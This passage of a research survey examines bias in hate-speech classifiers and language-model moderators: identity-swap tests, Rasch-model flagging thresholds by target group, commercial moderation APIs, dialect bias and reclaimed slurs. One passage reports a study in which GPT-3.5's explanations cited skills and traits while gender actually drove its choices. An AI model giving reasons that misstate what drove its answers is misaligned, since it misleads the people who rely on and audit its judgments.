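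OpenAI's GPT-3.5, an early LLM, had the same weakness as the first BERT model. Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024) ran HateCheck on it in autumn 2023 for *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*. GPT-3.5 missed only 2% of all hateful sentences, but nearly half of those misses were sentences about women, although each group appears in a similar number of sentences. The paper lists the figure for women, 47.6%, as an "error rate", but it must be a share of the model's errors, since the figures for the seven groups add up to about 100% and a miss rate that high would not fit the 2% overall. In the same study, Meta's Llama 2 missed almost no hateful sentences but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Like MiniMax, it flagged so readily that there were few misses to be spread unevenly across groups.

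### What the models gave as reasons

Wang and Song also compared the rationales that the models wrote for different versions of a sentence. These are three of their pairs:

| Model and template | Rationale when the sentence names women | Rationale when it names trans people |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4: "I really can't stand [group] like you." | "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" | "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group" |
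| DeepSeek: "I have so much disdain for these [group]." | "personal disdain", with no protected characteristic as its target | "strong disdain toward transgender people as a group" |
| GLM: "I really am just going to murder that [group member]." | "hyperbolic expression of frustration targeting an individual" | "explicit threat of violence targeting a trans person" |

In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught at least one other version. In 22 of these, the rationale for the miss denied that the sentence attacked a group or treated it as a personal matter, while a rationale for another version cited the target's protected status. DeepSeek showed the same contrast in 9 of 16 such templates and GLM in 4 of 6.

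These pairs show that the models did not apply their stated criteria consistently. If the word "you" makes "I really can't stand women like you" about one person, it does the same for the sentence about trans people. The stated reason supports the same verdict on both, so it cannot fully explain why the verdicts differ. In practice, a moderator who reads "personal dislike" next to a flagged or unflagged post may accept the model's verdict for that reason.

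The rationales cannot show what happened inside the model, and such explanations can be misleading. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender. Matton and colleagues call explanations faithful to the extent that the factors they mention most are the ones that change the answer. Explanations therefore need to be checked against tests such as this swap, which provides evidence of what influenced the answer.

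Wang and Song accept this limit and treat the rationales only as a model's stated criteria. Their prompt lists the label before the reason. If a model writes them in that order, the written reason cannot have caused the label, although some models may generate hidden reasoning first. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, warns that asking for an explanation can itself influence the decision. A platform that asks only for a label might therefore find a different gap.

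Part of the contrast also follows from the comparison itself, because a model that labels a sentence "non-hateful" will normally give a reason, and one of the most obvious is that the sentence does not attack a group. The contrast is not limited to women, since it also appeared in 9 of the 15 templates where Hy4 missed a sentence about immigrants.

The counting method may inflate the figure for women. Wang and Song searched the rationales for set phrases, and they counted "toward a woman" as a sign that the model was treating hostility as personal. Their list has no matching phrase for "toward a Muslim" or "toward an immigrant". The quoted pairs show that the contrast is real, but 22 out of 30 is a rough count. The rationales are most useful for suggesting hypotheses, for example that Hy4 tends to treat hostility to women as a quarrel between individuals. Researchers could test this one by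 rewriting the sentences so that they plainly concern women in general. There is already evidence against the explanation that the model simply lacks information, because a definition that names sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

### Why most false-positive gaps shrank

When Wang and Song compared identical sentences about different groups, the models still missed toxic sentences about women more often, but most differences in false positives became much smaller. The clearest case is GLM's 10.4% false-positive rate for Black people, which came mostly from sentences with reclaimed slurs. GLM flagged eight of HateCheck's 19 harmless sentences with a reclaimed anti-Black slur, but only about one in twenty of the other harmless sentences about Black people.

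The shared templates leave out reclaimed slurs because no equivalent exists for Muslims or immigrants. GLM's remaining excess for Black people on these templates comes from only about five sentences. False positives for gay people also came mostly from reclaimed slurs and from harmless words that resemble slurs.

GLM's errors therefore depend more on the kind of language used than on the mention of a group. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, which a single sentence does not show.

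The evidence that false-positive rates are equal is weaker than the evidence that miss rates differ. With 96 harmless templates, one extra error raises a group's rate by about one point. MiniMax's excess for immigrants was 2.6 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 6.1. DeepSeek's excess for women was exactly zero, and so were both ends of its interval, because resampling the templates cannot produce a difference that none of them shows. But if a difference affects 1% of harmless sentences, there is about a 38% chance that none of 96 templates would show it.

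### How far the result reaches

HateCheck's sentences average about nine words, and the researchers wrote them for the test. Small changes in such wording can greatly change the measured bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded five templates from an older toxicity test in 43 ways that kept the meaning close, for instance by changing "is a" to "can be described as a". For one classifier, the measured disparity in false negatives rose by 127% and the disparity in false positives fell by 25%.

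Wang and Song's result is less fragile than that because it averages over 325 hateful templates, and Hy4's misses are spread over 13 of HateCheck's 29 tests. But it doesn't measure the gap in real posts, which involve sarcasm, images and earlier messages. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write test sentences that were more varied and natural than the templates. Sentences generated this way usually differ in more than the group they mention, which makes comparisons between groups less informative unless researchers also swap the groups within each sentence.

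Showing that a verdict changes with the group, as Hy4's did in 10.5% of hateful templates, requires no gold label. The gold label, which depends on the definition of hate speech, only determines which verdict counts as the error. By HateCheck's definition, Hy4 was wrong to pass "I really can't stand women like you." Under a narrower rule that requires dehumanising language or a call for violence, that verdict would be right, and the model would instead be over-flagging the same sentence about other groups. The inconsistency would remain, but the remedy would be to raise the flagging threshold for the other groups.

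The models may also have been trained on the test itself. HateCheck's sentences and labels are public, and Röttger and colleagues suggested using them as training material. Outsiders often cannot check for overlap. *HateModerate* (2023), another test of hate speech classifiers, could not do so for OpenAI's and Perspective's systems because the companies had not released their training data. Exposure might well have raised the balanced accuracies, but it is a poor explanation for the gap, because a model that had memorised the answers would also label the sentences about women as hateful. If anything, memorisation would make the gap look smaller.

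All four models come from Chinese providers, and the test is in English and reflects Western legal categories. GPT-3.5 showed the same weakness, so it is not exclusive to Chinese models, but GPT-3.5 is old. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) swapped groups on a much larger scale, using 125 group labels and more than 1.3 million generated sentences. They compared seven systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the same hateful sentences scored 0.82 out of 1 when they named groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.77 for gender and 0.58 for social class. The gender score is an average across nine labels, so it does not show how the systems treated the plain word "women". It is therefore unclear whether the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share Hy4's gap.

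### Does a swap keep the meaning?

An identity-swap test assumes that the correct verdict is the same for every group. Garg and colleagues call a swap asymmetric when this assumption fails. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. They expected asymmetric swaps to be more common among toxic comments than harmless ones, because an insult often relies on a stereotype about one group. If they are right, the assumption is less reliable for Wang and Song's main finding, which concerns hateful sentences.

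Large automatic tests are especially prone to this problem. Fasching and Lelkes combined every phrase with every group, including the phrase "need to go back to where they came from", which is a familiar demand for expulsion when applied to immigrants but hardly makes sense when applied to deaf people or Boomers. As a partial remedy, *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) suggests discarding swaps that change how likely the sentence is. A follow-up paper, *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021), also concludes that a fair classifier need not give equal results for every swap, and that context should determine when it does.

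HateCheck's shared templates avoid the crudest cases, since at least four of five annotators accepted the same label for every version. But two sentences can both be hateful without being equally hateful, and some swaps do seem to change the meaning. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, so "I really am just going to murder that woman" may express anger at one person who happens to be female. A speaker who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention a trait when English does not require it, which suggests that the trait matters to the threat. Similarly, Hy4 treated "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as a comment on immigration policy, a reading that is not available if the sentence names women or Muslims.

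This argument can apply to some of the misses, but not to "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general and has nothing to do with policy. HateCheck labels whether each hateful sentence attacks a group as a whole or individual members, so researchers could measure the gap separately for the two kinds. A difference in meaning could plausibly explain a gap confined to sentences about individuals, but if the gap were just as large for sentences about whole groups, unequal treatment would be the better explanation.

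Shared templates also leave out abuse that only makes sense when aimed at women. *MISO-BR* (2026), a collection of Brazilian Portuguese texts for detecting misogyny, argues that misogyny takes distinct forms and tends to attack a woman's standing to speak instead of her argument. A comment telling a female politician to go back to the kitchen has no natural counterpart about Muslims, so an identity-swap test can't include it. Hy4's 8.3-point gap therefore describes generic insults aimed at women, and Hy4 could miss specifically misogynistic abuse more or less often.

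## Flagging thresholds by target group in current models

Real comments seldom come in matched versions for different target groups, but researchers can still compare groups using a Rasch model. This statistical method comes from educational testing, where it separates the quality of an essay from the strictness of the examiner. For toxicity, it separates how hateful a comment is from the flagging threshold of the person or language model rating it. Researchers can then check whether a rater's threshold changes with the target group.

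### How the Rasch model works

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied the method to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. In August and September 2019, 11,143 people in the United States rated the comments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, by answering ten questions about each one. The questions ranged from how respectful the comment was to whether it called for killing a large number of people from a group. Most had five possible answers, ordered so that a higher answer always meant more hate.

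The model predicts how a rater chooses between two neighbouring answers:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here p_k is the probability of one answer, such as "agree", and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder one, such as "neither agree nor disagree". Their ratio is the odds of the more hateful answer. The model estimates the four terms on the right from all the ratings together:

| Term | What it describes | What a higher value means |
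|---|---|---|
| θ | The comment | The comment is more hateful, so raters choose higher answers |
| δ | The survey question | Only very hateful comments get high answers, as with the question about killing |
| α | The rater | The rater has a higher flagging threshold and chooses lower answers |
| τ | The step between two answers | Raters are more reluctant to take that step |

Papers on Rasch models call α "severity", but a severe rater in this sense is one who flags less.

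Each person rated 26 comments, six of them from a shared set. This overlap lets the model distinguish a rater with a low threshold from one who happened to see hateful comments.

This formula gives each rater a single threshold for all target groups. To test whether that is right, researchers subtract another term, β, which has its own value for each combination of rater and target group:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ − β

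If β is zero for every group, the rater applies the same threshold to all of them. A positive β means a higher threshold for texts about that group, and a negative β means a lower one. Statisticians call this check differential rater functioning.

Suppose a comment's hate score is 1.0, the question's difficulty is 0.5, the step from "neither" to "agree" is 0.6, and a language model's threshold is −0.5. Without a group term, the right-hand side is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the odds of "agree" over "neither" are e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1. If the comment is about Muslims and the model's β for Muslims is −0.3, the sum rises to 0.7 and the odds become 2.0 to 1. If an equally hateful comment is about gay people and β is +0.3, the sum falls to 0.1 and the odds become 1.1 to 1.

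Researchers often report the group term as an odds ratio, e^β, which here is 0.74 for Muslims and 1.35 for gay people. A ratio above 1 means fewer flags. At 1.35, the odds of the more hateful answer equal the odds predicted by the model's overall threshold divided by 1.35.

### Nine models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine language models available in spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the same ten questions. They fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings alone, so a model's threshold shows how its judgments differ from those of people who rated the same comments.

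The first comparison used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily. GPT-5.4 had the highest threshold, at −0.18, followed by Gemini at −0.26. Claude was at −0.49, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B at −0.76, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B below −1. The difference of 0.58 between the two OpenAI models means that the odds that GPT-OSS will rate a comment as more hateful are about 1.8 times those for GPT-5.4.

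Humans and models nevertheless rank comments similarly. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a second scale from the models' ratings alone, on a larger set of comments, its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.92. The models differ from humans mainly in their threshold for flagging a comment.

A model's threshold for flagging a comment also depends on the question it is asked. All nine models were especially likely to answer yes when asked directly whether a comment contained hate speech. They were generally less likely than their overall thresholds predicted to say that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. For example, when a comment used profanity to demand that an immigrant learn the language, 65% of human raters called it dehumanising, but only 22% of the models did. An operator who asks only "Is this hate speech?" should therefore expect more flags than one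 who asks about specific harms.

The order of the questions can also shift a threshold considerably, even though changing it mentions no group and adds no information. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order so that genocide came first, four of the nine models had significantly higher thresholds. The odds of a more hateful answer fell by a factor ranging from 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 to 1.84 for GPT-OSS.

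Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily. The correlation between threshold and score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, was 0.52. Capability accounts for only about 27% of the variation in thresholds, and models from the same company often differed widely. Capability itself may not be the cause of the higher thresholds, because more capable models are usually newer, and companies may have changed how they train models to handle sensitive material.

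### Thresholds for different target groups

Sachdeva and Boudol compared groups using 5,990 comments. At least four people had rated each comment, and at least 75% of its raters agreed on a single target group. The comments covered 14 groups defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion, or sexuality.

The nine models and 14 groups give 126 values of β, and 82 of them differed significantly from zero. Chance alone would produce only about 13, even at a significance level of 10%, the loosest the paper marks. Llama 3.3 70B and xAI's Grok 4.1 had the largest number of significant differences.

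All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims, and most had lower thresholds for comments about Jews. Thresholds were generally higher for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds, while the less capable ones all had lower thresholds. An average over the nine models would hide this split. An operator who replaces a weaker model with a stronger one may therefore go from flagging comments about Black people too readily to missing more of the hateful ones.

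These group terms measure departures from a model's own overall threshold, not from the median human's. For example, if a model has an overall threshold of −0.49 and a β of +0.20 for gay people, its threshold for comments about them is −0.29. That is still lower than GPT-5.4's overall threshold and therefore lower than the median human's. A higher threshold for a group means that the model flags comments about that group less readily than it flags others, though it may still flag them more readily than most people would.

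A statistically significant difference can still be small, because some of the tests use thousands of answers. The tests also treat a model's ten answers about the same comment as independent, which they aren't, so some of the 82 differences may be less certain than they appear.

### Is the human scale neutral between groups?

The group terms are only as accurate as the human scores they are based on. If the people who rated the comments in 2019 were lenient towards hostility to Muslims, comments hostile to Muslims received hate scores that are too low. A model that applied the same threshold to every group would then appear to have a lower threshold for comments about Muslims.

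High agreement among raters would not rule this out because, as Kennedy and colleagues point out, raters can agree closely on a biased assessment. The same applies to the language models. On the direct question about hate speech, their agreement with one another was 0.86, on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 among the human raters.

The human scores appear to depend on who did the rating. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) analysed 4,276 Black and white annotators from the same project who had rated comments about both Black and white people. They estimated a separate threshold for each annotator and target group. For the median Black annotator, the odds of a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted white people. For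 the median white annotator, the figure was 0.97. The pattern also varied with annotators' politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not significantly with their income or education.

On the Rasch model's scale, these medians are 0.35 and −0.03. If all the raters had been Black, comments about Black people would have scored roughly 0.38 higher, relative to comments about white people, than if all the raters had been white. That is more than the group terms of 0.3 in the worked example, so the choice of raters could create or cancel a disparity of that size. We can't tell from this difference which raters are right, and Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for such differences because they see no clear true rating to measure it against.

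However, a skewed scale affects every model equally. If the scores of all comments about a group are 0.2 too low, the group term falls by 0.2 for all nine models, and the differences between them stay the same. The gap between more and less capable models on comments about Black people therefore can't come from the scale, although the scale determines which models fall above and below zero. The low thresholds for comments about Muslims are more open to doubt because all nine models share them, and a lenient human score would produce the same pattern as a shared tendency in the models.

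Researchers could test this by building separate scales from the ratings of Muslim and non-Muslim annotators. The dataset records annotators' demographics and the groups each comment targets, according to *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022). If the low thresholds disappeared on the scale built from Muslim annotators' ratings, the original human scores would be the likelier cause. There may be too few Muslim annotators for a precise answer.

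### Llama Guard 3

Results from classifiers already in use provide a partial check, because they rely on other texts and other gold labels. The Llama Guard 3 figures in *PersonaHate* come from a test set that *HateBench* (2025) introduced to see how well classifiers recognise hate speech written by language models. Six models generated its texts, which cover 34 groups in these categories:

| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
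|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 94.7% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| National origin | 93.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Disability | 89.4% | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| Gender | 92.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Race | 87.7% | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| Sexuality | 84.4% | 73.0% | 78.3% |

A higher flagging threshold would explain Llama Guard 3's results for gender better than its results for sexuality. Raising a threshold usually lowers recall and raises precision, since the classifier flags only the clearest cases. Recall is low for both groups, but precision is high only for gender. Llama Guard 3 may have more trouble telling hateful from harmless texts about sexuality, or the test may contain fewer hateful texts about it, which would lower precision by itself.

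Llama Guard 3 also had an F1 of only 73.8% for texts about men, 79.1% for texts about Native Americans and 80.2% for texts about Asians. These figures may not carry over to real comments. The model's overall F1 was only 55.5% on a version of the human-rated comments that Sachdeva and Boudol used, with each score converted to a label of hateful or not hateful. A different share of hateful comments could account for part of that drop.

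### Commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* tested five commercial services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The services were OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Google's Natural Language API, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Perspective. Google's Natural Language API used a fine-tuned version of the language model PaLM 2, while Perspective's models were based on BERT.

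The researchers compared eight groups, using test sets in which half the texts about each group were toxic. Base rates therefore can't explain the differences between groups. The even split also removes one of the objections to pinned AUC, the measure they used.

Google's service had the most extreme results. ToxiGen, one of the datasets, consists largely of machine-generated texts in which the hate is often implicit. The test included 200 toxic and 200 harmless texts about Jews, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. Its pinned AUC for this group was 0.49, about what random scores would give, so moving the cut-off would not fix this.

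Other group differences changed with the dataset. On Civil Comments, which contains long comments from online forums, OpenAI's service had a pinned AUC of 0.72 for texts about LGBTQ people, its lowest for any group. On HateXplain, which contains short posts from Twitter and Gab, its pinned AUC for the same group was 0.95, its highest. Amazon's service also had its lowest score for this group on Civil Comments (0.85) and its highest on HateXplain (0.90). An auditor using only one of these datasets could have concluded that both services performed worst or best on texts about LGBTQ people, depending on the dataset.

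The researchers also ran an identity-swap test, replacing 34 terms for minorities and women with terms for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian". They used 25,738 sentence pairs from short templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. All five services gave higher scores, on average, to sentences with LGBTQ terms than to the versions with "straight" or similar words. The difference was largest for the word "gay", at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

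Amazon's service also gave much higher scores to harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews than to the same sentences about Christians. This difference disappeared in hateful sentences, perhaps because the rest of the sentence had already brought the score close to its maximum. Sentences about Latinos mostly received lower scores than those about white people. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

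### When systems disagree about the same sentence

The choice of system can change how much protection a group receives. In the large swap test by Fasching and Lelkes, the average score across all hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation endpoint. For 98 of the 125 group labels, the standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2.

The differences between groups also varied by model. OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored hateful sentences about Christians 0.40 higher than the same sentences about "woke people". The difference was 0.12 for GPT-4o and only 0.03 for Mistral's endpoint. Many policies protect religion but not political opinion, so a large difference here isn't necessarily a mistake. But a platform that changed supplier would moderate the same insults differently, even if its written rules stayed the same.

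Fasching and Lelkes asked the general-purpose models to rate each text from 1 to 10 and to decide whether to flag it, then estimated the score at which each model became more likely to flag a text than not. For Mistral Large, this point was around 0.4 for texts about Christians and around 0.5 for texts about Asians, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a score between these two points, the model was more likely than not to flag a text about Christians, but not one about Asians. An operator who checks only the scores could miss this disparity in the verdicts.

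The dedicated endpoints seemed to apply the same cut-off to every group, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral. But a fixed cut-off doesn't ensure equal treatment, because sentences that differed only in the group mentioned still received different scores.

The tests also included 318,750 positive sentences, such as "All [group] are great people." When the group label was not a slur, most systems gave these sentences an average hate score below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's endpoint averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint also gave the highest scores to hateful sentences.

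To check whether their prompt's wording caused the disagreement, Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, ten times each, with the four general-purpose models. The prompts differed in length, detail and definition of hate speech. Each model's answers agreed closely across prompts, scoring above 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the models. A prompt could still change the threshold for one group, since overall agreement can stay high even if answers about a few labels shift.

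### Patterns that recur and patterns that reverse

The most consistent pattern is that models readily flag texts about Muslims. All nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested do this, as does Amazon's older service for harmless sentences. The Amazon result comes from swapped sentences and doesn't depend on human hate scores, so a lenient human scale probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. Google's service, however, showed no large difference of this kind in the swap test. Texts about Jews show a similar but less regular pattern.

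The results for women conflict more. The services in *Lost in Moderation* were generally most accurate on texts about women, but some of the models in Wang and Song's HateCheck test missed hateful sentences about women unusually often. The two studies used different texts and measures, so this doesn't show that classifiers have become worse at recognising misogyny.

Classifiers seem to have gone from flagging comments about gay people too readily to not flagging them readily enough. In 2024 the word "gay" raised the scores of commercial services, but the models tested in 2026 generally had higher thresholds for comments about gay people. Training may have changed, as companies have known about the older problem since at least 2018. The difference may also come from the studies' baselines. The swap test compares a sentence about gay people with the same sentence about straight people, while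 the Rasch model compares a language model's rating with a human one. Suppose people give a comment about gay people a hate score of 0.8, and a classifier gives it 0.7 but gives the version about straight people 0.5. The swap test would show that the classifier flags texts about gay people too readily, while the comparison with human ratings would suggest that it doesn't flag them readily enough. Researchers would have to run both tests on the same models to find out whether classifiers have really changed.

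## Dialect and reclaimed slurs

The disparities described so far depend on the group a text is about, but classifiers can also treat author groups differently when dialect hints at who wrote a text. Most research on this concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect spoken by many but not all Black Americans and by some people who are not Black.

### From annotation to label to prediction

Bias can enter before annotation begins. Abuse is rare in a random sample of tweets, so researchers often collect training data by searching for words on lists of offensive terms. Some of these words are common in everyday AAE, so the search also brings in many harmless AAE tweets. Annotators who don't know the dialect may then mark a friendly greeting as offensive. A classifier trained on their labels gives higher toxicity scores to texts that contain the dialect's words.

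In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied how labels affect classifiers' predictions, using two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

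A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the language typical of white users. A classifier trained on the second collection wrongly labelled 26.0% of the non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of the white-aligned ones. These rates are accurate only if the annotators' labels are correct. If annotators had already mislabelled harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the real false-positive rates were higher.

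The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), probably because annotators labelled so many AAE tweets offensive. An auditor who compared only accuracy would conclude that the classifier favoured AAE.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets by users whose language was mostly typical of Black or of white Americans. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. Another labelled 17.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 8.0% of the white-aligned tweets abusive.

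Davidson and colleagues tested how much a few words contributed by comparing only tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", which was 15 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. Most gaps narrowed, and some reversed. The first classifier labelled 41.8% of these Black-aligned tweets offensive and 34.7% of the white-aligned ones, but it labelled more of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech. Individual words explain part of the disparity, and other features of the dialect may explain the rest. But the researchers had no gold labels for these tweets, so they could not rule out real differences in content.

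Better annotation may not be enough to remove this bias. One of the five collections was labeled by feminist and anti-racist activists, yet the classifier trained on it labeled 2.3% of Black-aligned tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of white-aligned ones. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn a false link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels. Suppose a keyword search yields a collection in which 60% of the AAE tweets are abusive, compared with 20% of the others. Dialect would help a classifier predict abuse within that collection but mislead it on ordinary posts.

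Classifiers of this older kind still show the problem. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used model, gave AAE texts an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of Standard American English texts.

### Telling human annotators about the author

Sap and colleagues also tested whether information about the author changes human ratings, an early human counterpart of prompt conditioning. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect or received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. Each tweet got five ratings under each condition, with these results for AAE tweets:

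| Information given to annotators | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly reduced ratings of whether it offended the rater personally.

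A drop in offensive ratings does not necessarily mean the ratings became more accurate. The sample deliberately included tweets with toxic labels, so annotators may have excused some real abuse as well as correcting misreadings. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such information can also add to annotators' implicit biases.

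### Dialect information in a language model's prompt

Dialect information had the opposite effect on language models. *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Okpala and Cheng, 2025) used models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 to label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers assigned AAE tweets to classes such as hate and abuse more often than tweets in Standard American English, and their false-positive rate was higher for AAE. When Okpala and Cheng added dialect information to the labelling prompt, the share of AAE tweets assigned to these classes rose.

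One possible explanation is that the models associate the dialect with unfavourable traits. Live Science's *Common AI models believe racist stereotypes about African Americans* describes a 2024 study in *Nature* that asked 12 models to judge speakers from their language alone. The models expressed racist stereotypes about AAE speakers but used positive words such as "brilliant" when asked directly about African Americans. If a model links AAE with hostility, naming the dialect could strengthen that link instead of explaining the unfamiliar wording.

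Stating the speaker's race can have a similar effect. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, tested four open-source models that process both text and images. The models were far more likely to call the same utterance "very offensive" when the text said the speaker was Black. Showing race in a picture instead reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

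Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, compared stated identity with dialect for five varieties of English. They took 3,000 sentences and either added an introduction such as "The Indian person said" or had Llama 3 8B rewrite the sentence in the dialect. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed in either direction for two of the varieties:

| Model | African American, stated | African American, dialect | British, stated | British, dialect |
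|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

British dialect changed verdicts more often than AAE in three of the four models, so these figures do not simply measure prejudice against minority dialects. But the models were more likely to relabel harmless sentences as "hateful" when they contained African American or Jamaican markers than when they contained markers of the other dialects. Verdicts on hateful sentences changed more often in the British, Indian and Singaporean versions.

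The dialect results are less reliable than those for stated identity, because rewriting a sentence in dialect sometimes changed its meaning. In one example, a wish to "shoot" some children became a wish for "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", so a milder verdict on the British version may be due to the milder threat. Introductions that stated an identity left the sentence unchanged, and the two stronger models, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, changed under 4% of their verdicts when one was added.

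### Why the speaker matters for a slur

The correct toxicity label for a text containing a reclaimed slur can depend on the writer's identity. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes a slur as both classifying someone as a member of a group and expressing an attitude towards that group, often disgust or hatred. Members who use the word proudly about themselves, or affectionately with friends, keep the classification but drop the contempt. Readers have less reason to assume that the contempt is absent when an outsider uses the word.

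Dorn and colleagues built a dataset from 109 tweets by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They inserted eight LGBTQ+ slurs into each tweet and asked gender-queer annotators to judge the results twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur names and once assuming the author did not. The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if a group member wrote them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider did. Part of this gap follows from the definition of harm they received, which counted pejorative use of a slur as harmful only when it came from an outsider.

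Even when a post's writer belonged to the group a slur targets, annotators objected more often if the post applied the slur to someone else. They were more tolerant of outsiders who quoted a slur or spoke out against it.

Members of a community also disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge posts containing a slur their own community has reclaimed. Even when the annotators assumed the author belonged to the community, their agreement on whether to report a post was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perspective's scores generally matched the annotators' judgments more closely when the annotators assumed the author was from outside the community.

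Some LLMs classify text mainly by whether it contains a slur. In Fasching and Lelkes's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation endpoint treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*. Other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. Either approach will misclassify some posts when there is no information about the speaker.

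### Stating the author's identity

Dorn and colleagues tested whether models make better judgments when the prompt states who is speaking. A basic prompt gave GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral the definition of harm and the post. Another version added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." The most detailed version also included four worked examples with explanations.

The paper reports precision and recall. With a base rate of 15.5%, Chouldechova's equation converts these into approximate error rates for posts by members:

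| Model and prompt | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, basic | 3% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5, identity and examples | 10% | 37% |
| Llama 2, basic | 10% | 70% |
| Llama 2, identity and examples | 22% | 21% |
| Mistral, basic | 35% | 38% |
| Mistral, identity and examples | 72% | 11% |

With the detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 became much better at separating harmful posts from harmless ones. Mistral mostly flagged fewer posts of both kinds and missed nearly three quarters of the harmful ones. Llama 2's improvement came from the examples, since stating the identity alone left its false-positive rate at about 77%. For GPT-3.5, stating the identity alone raised F1 from about 0.30 to 0.39, and the examples raised it further to 0.47.

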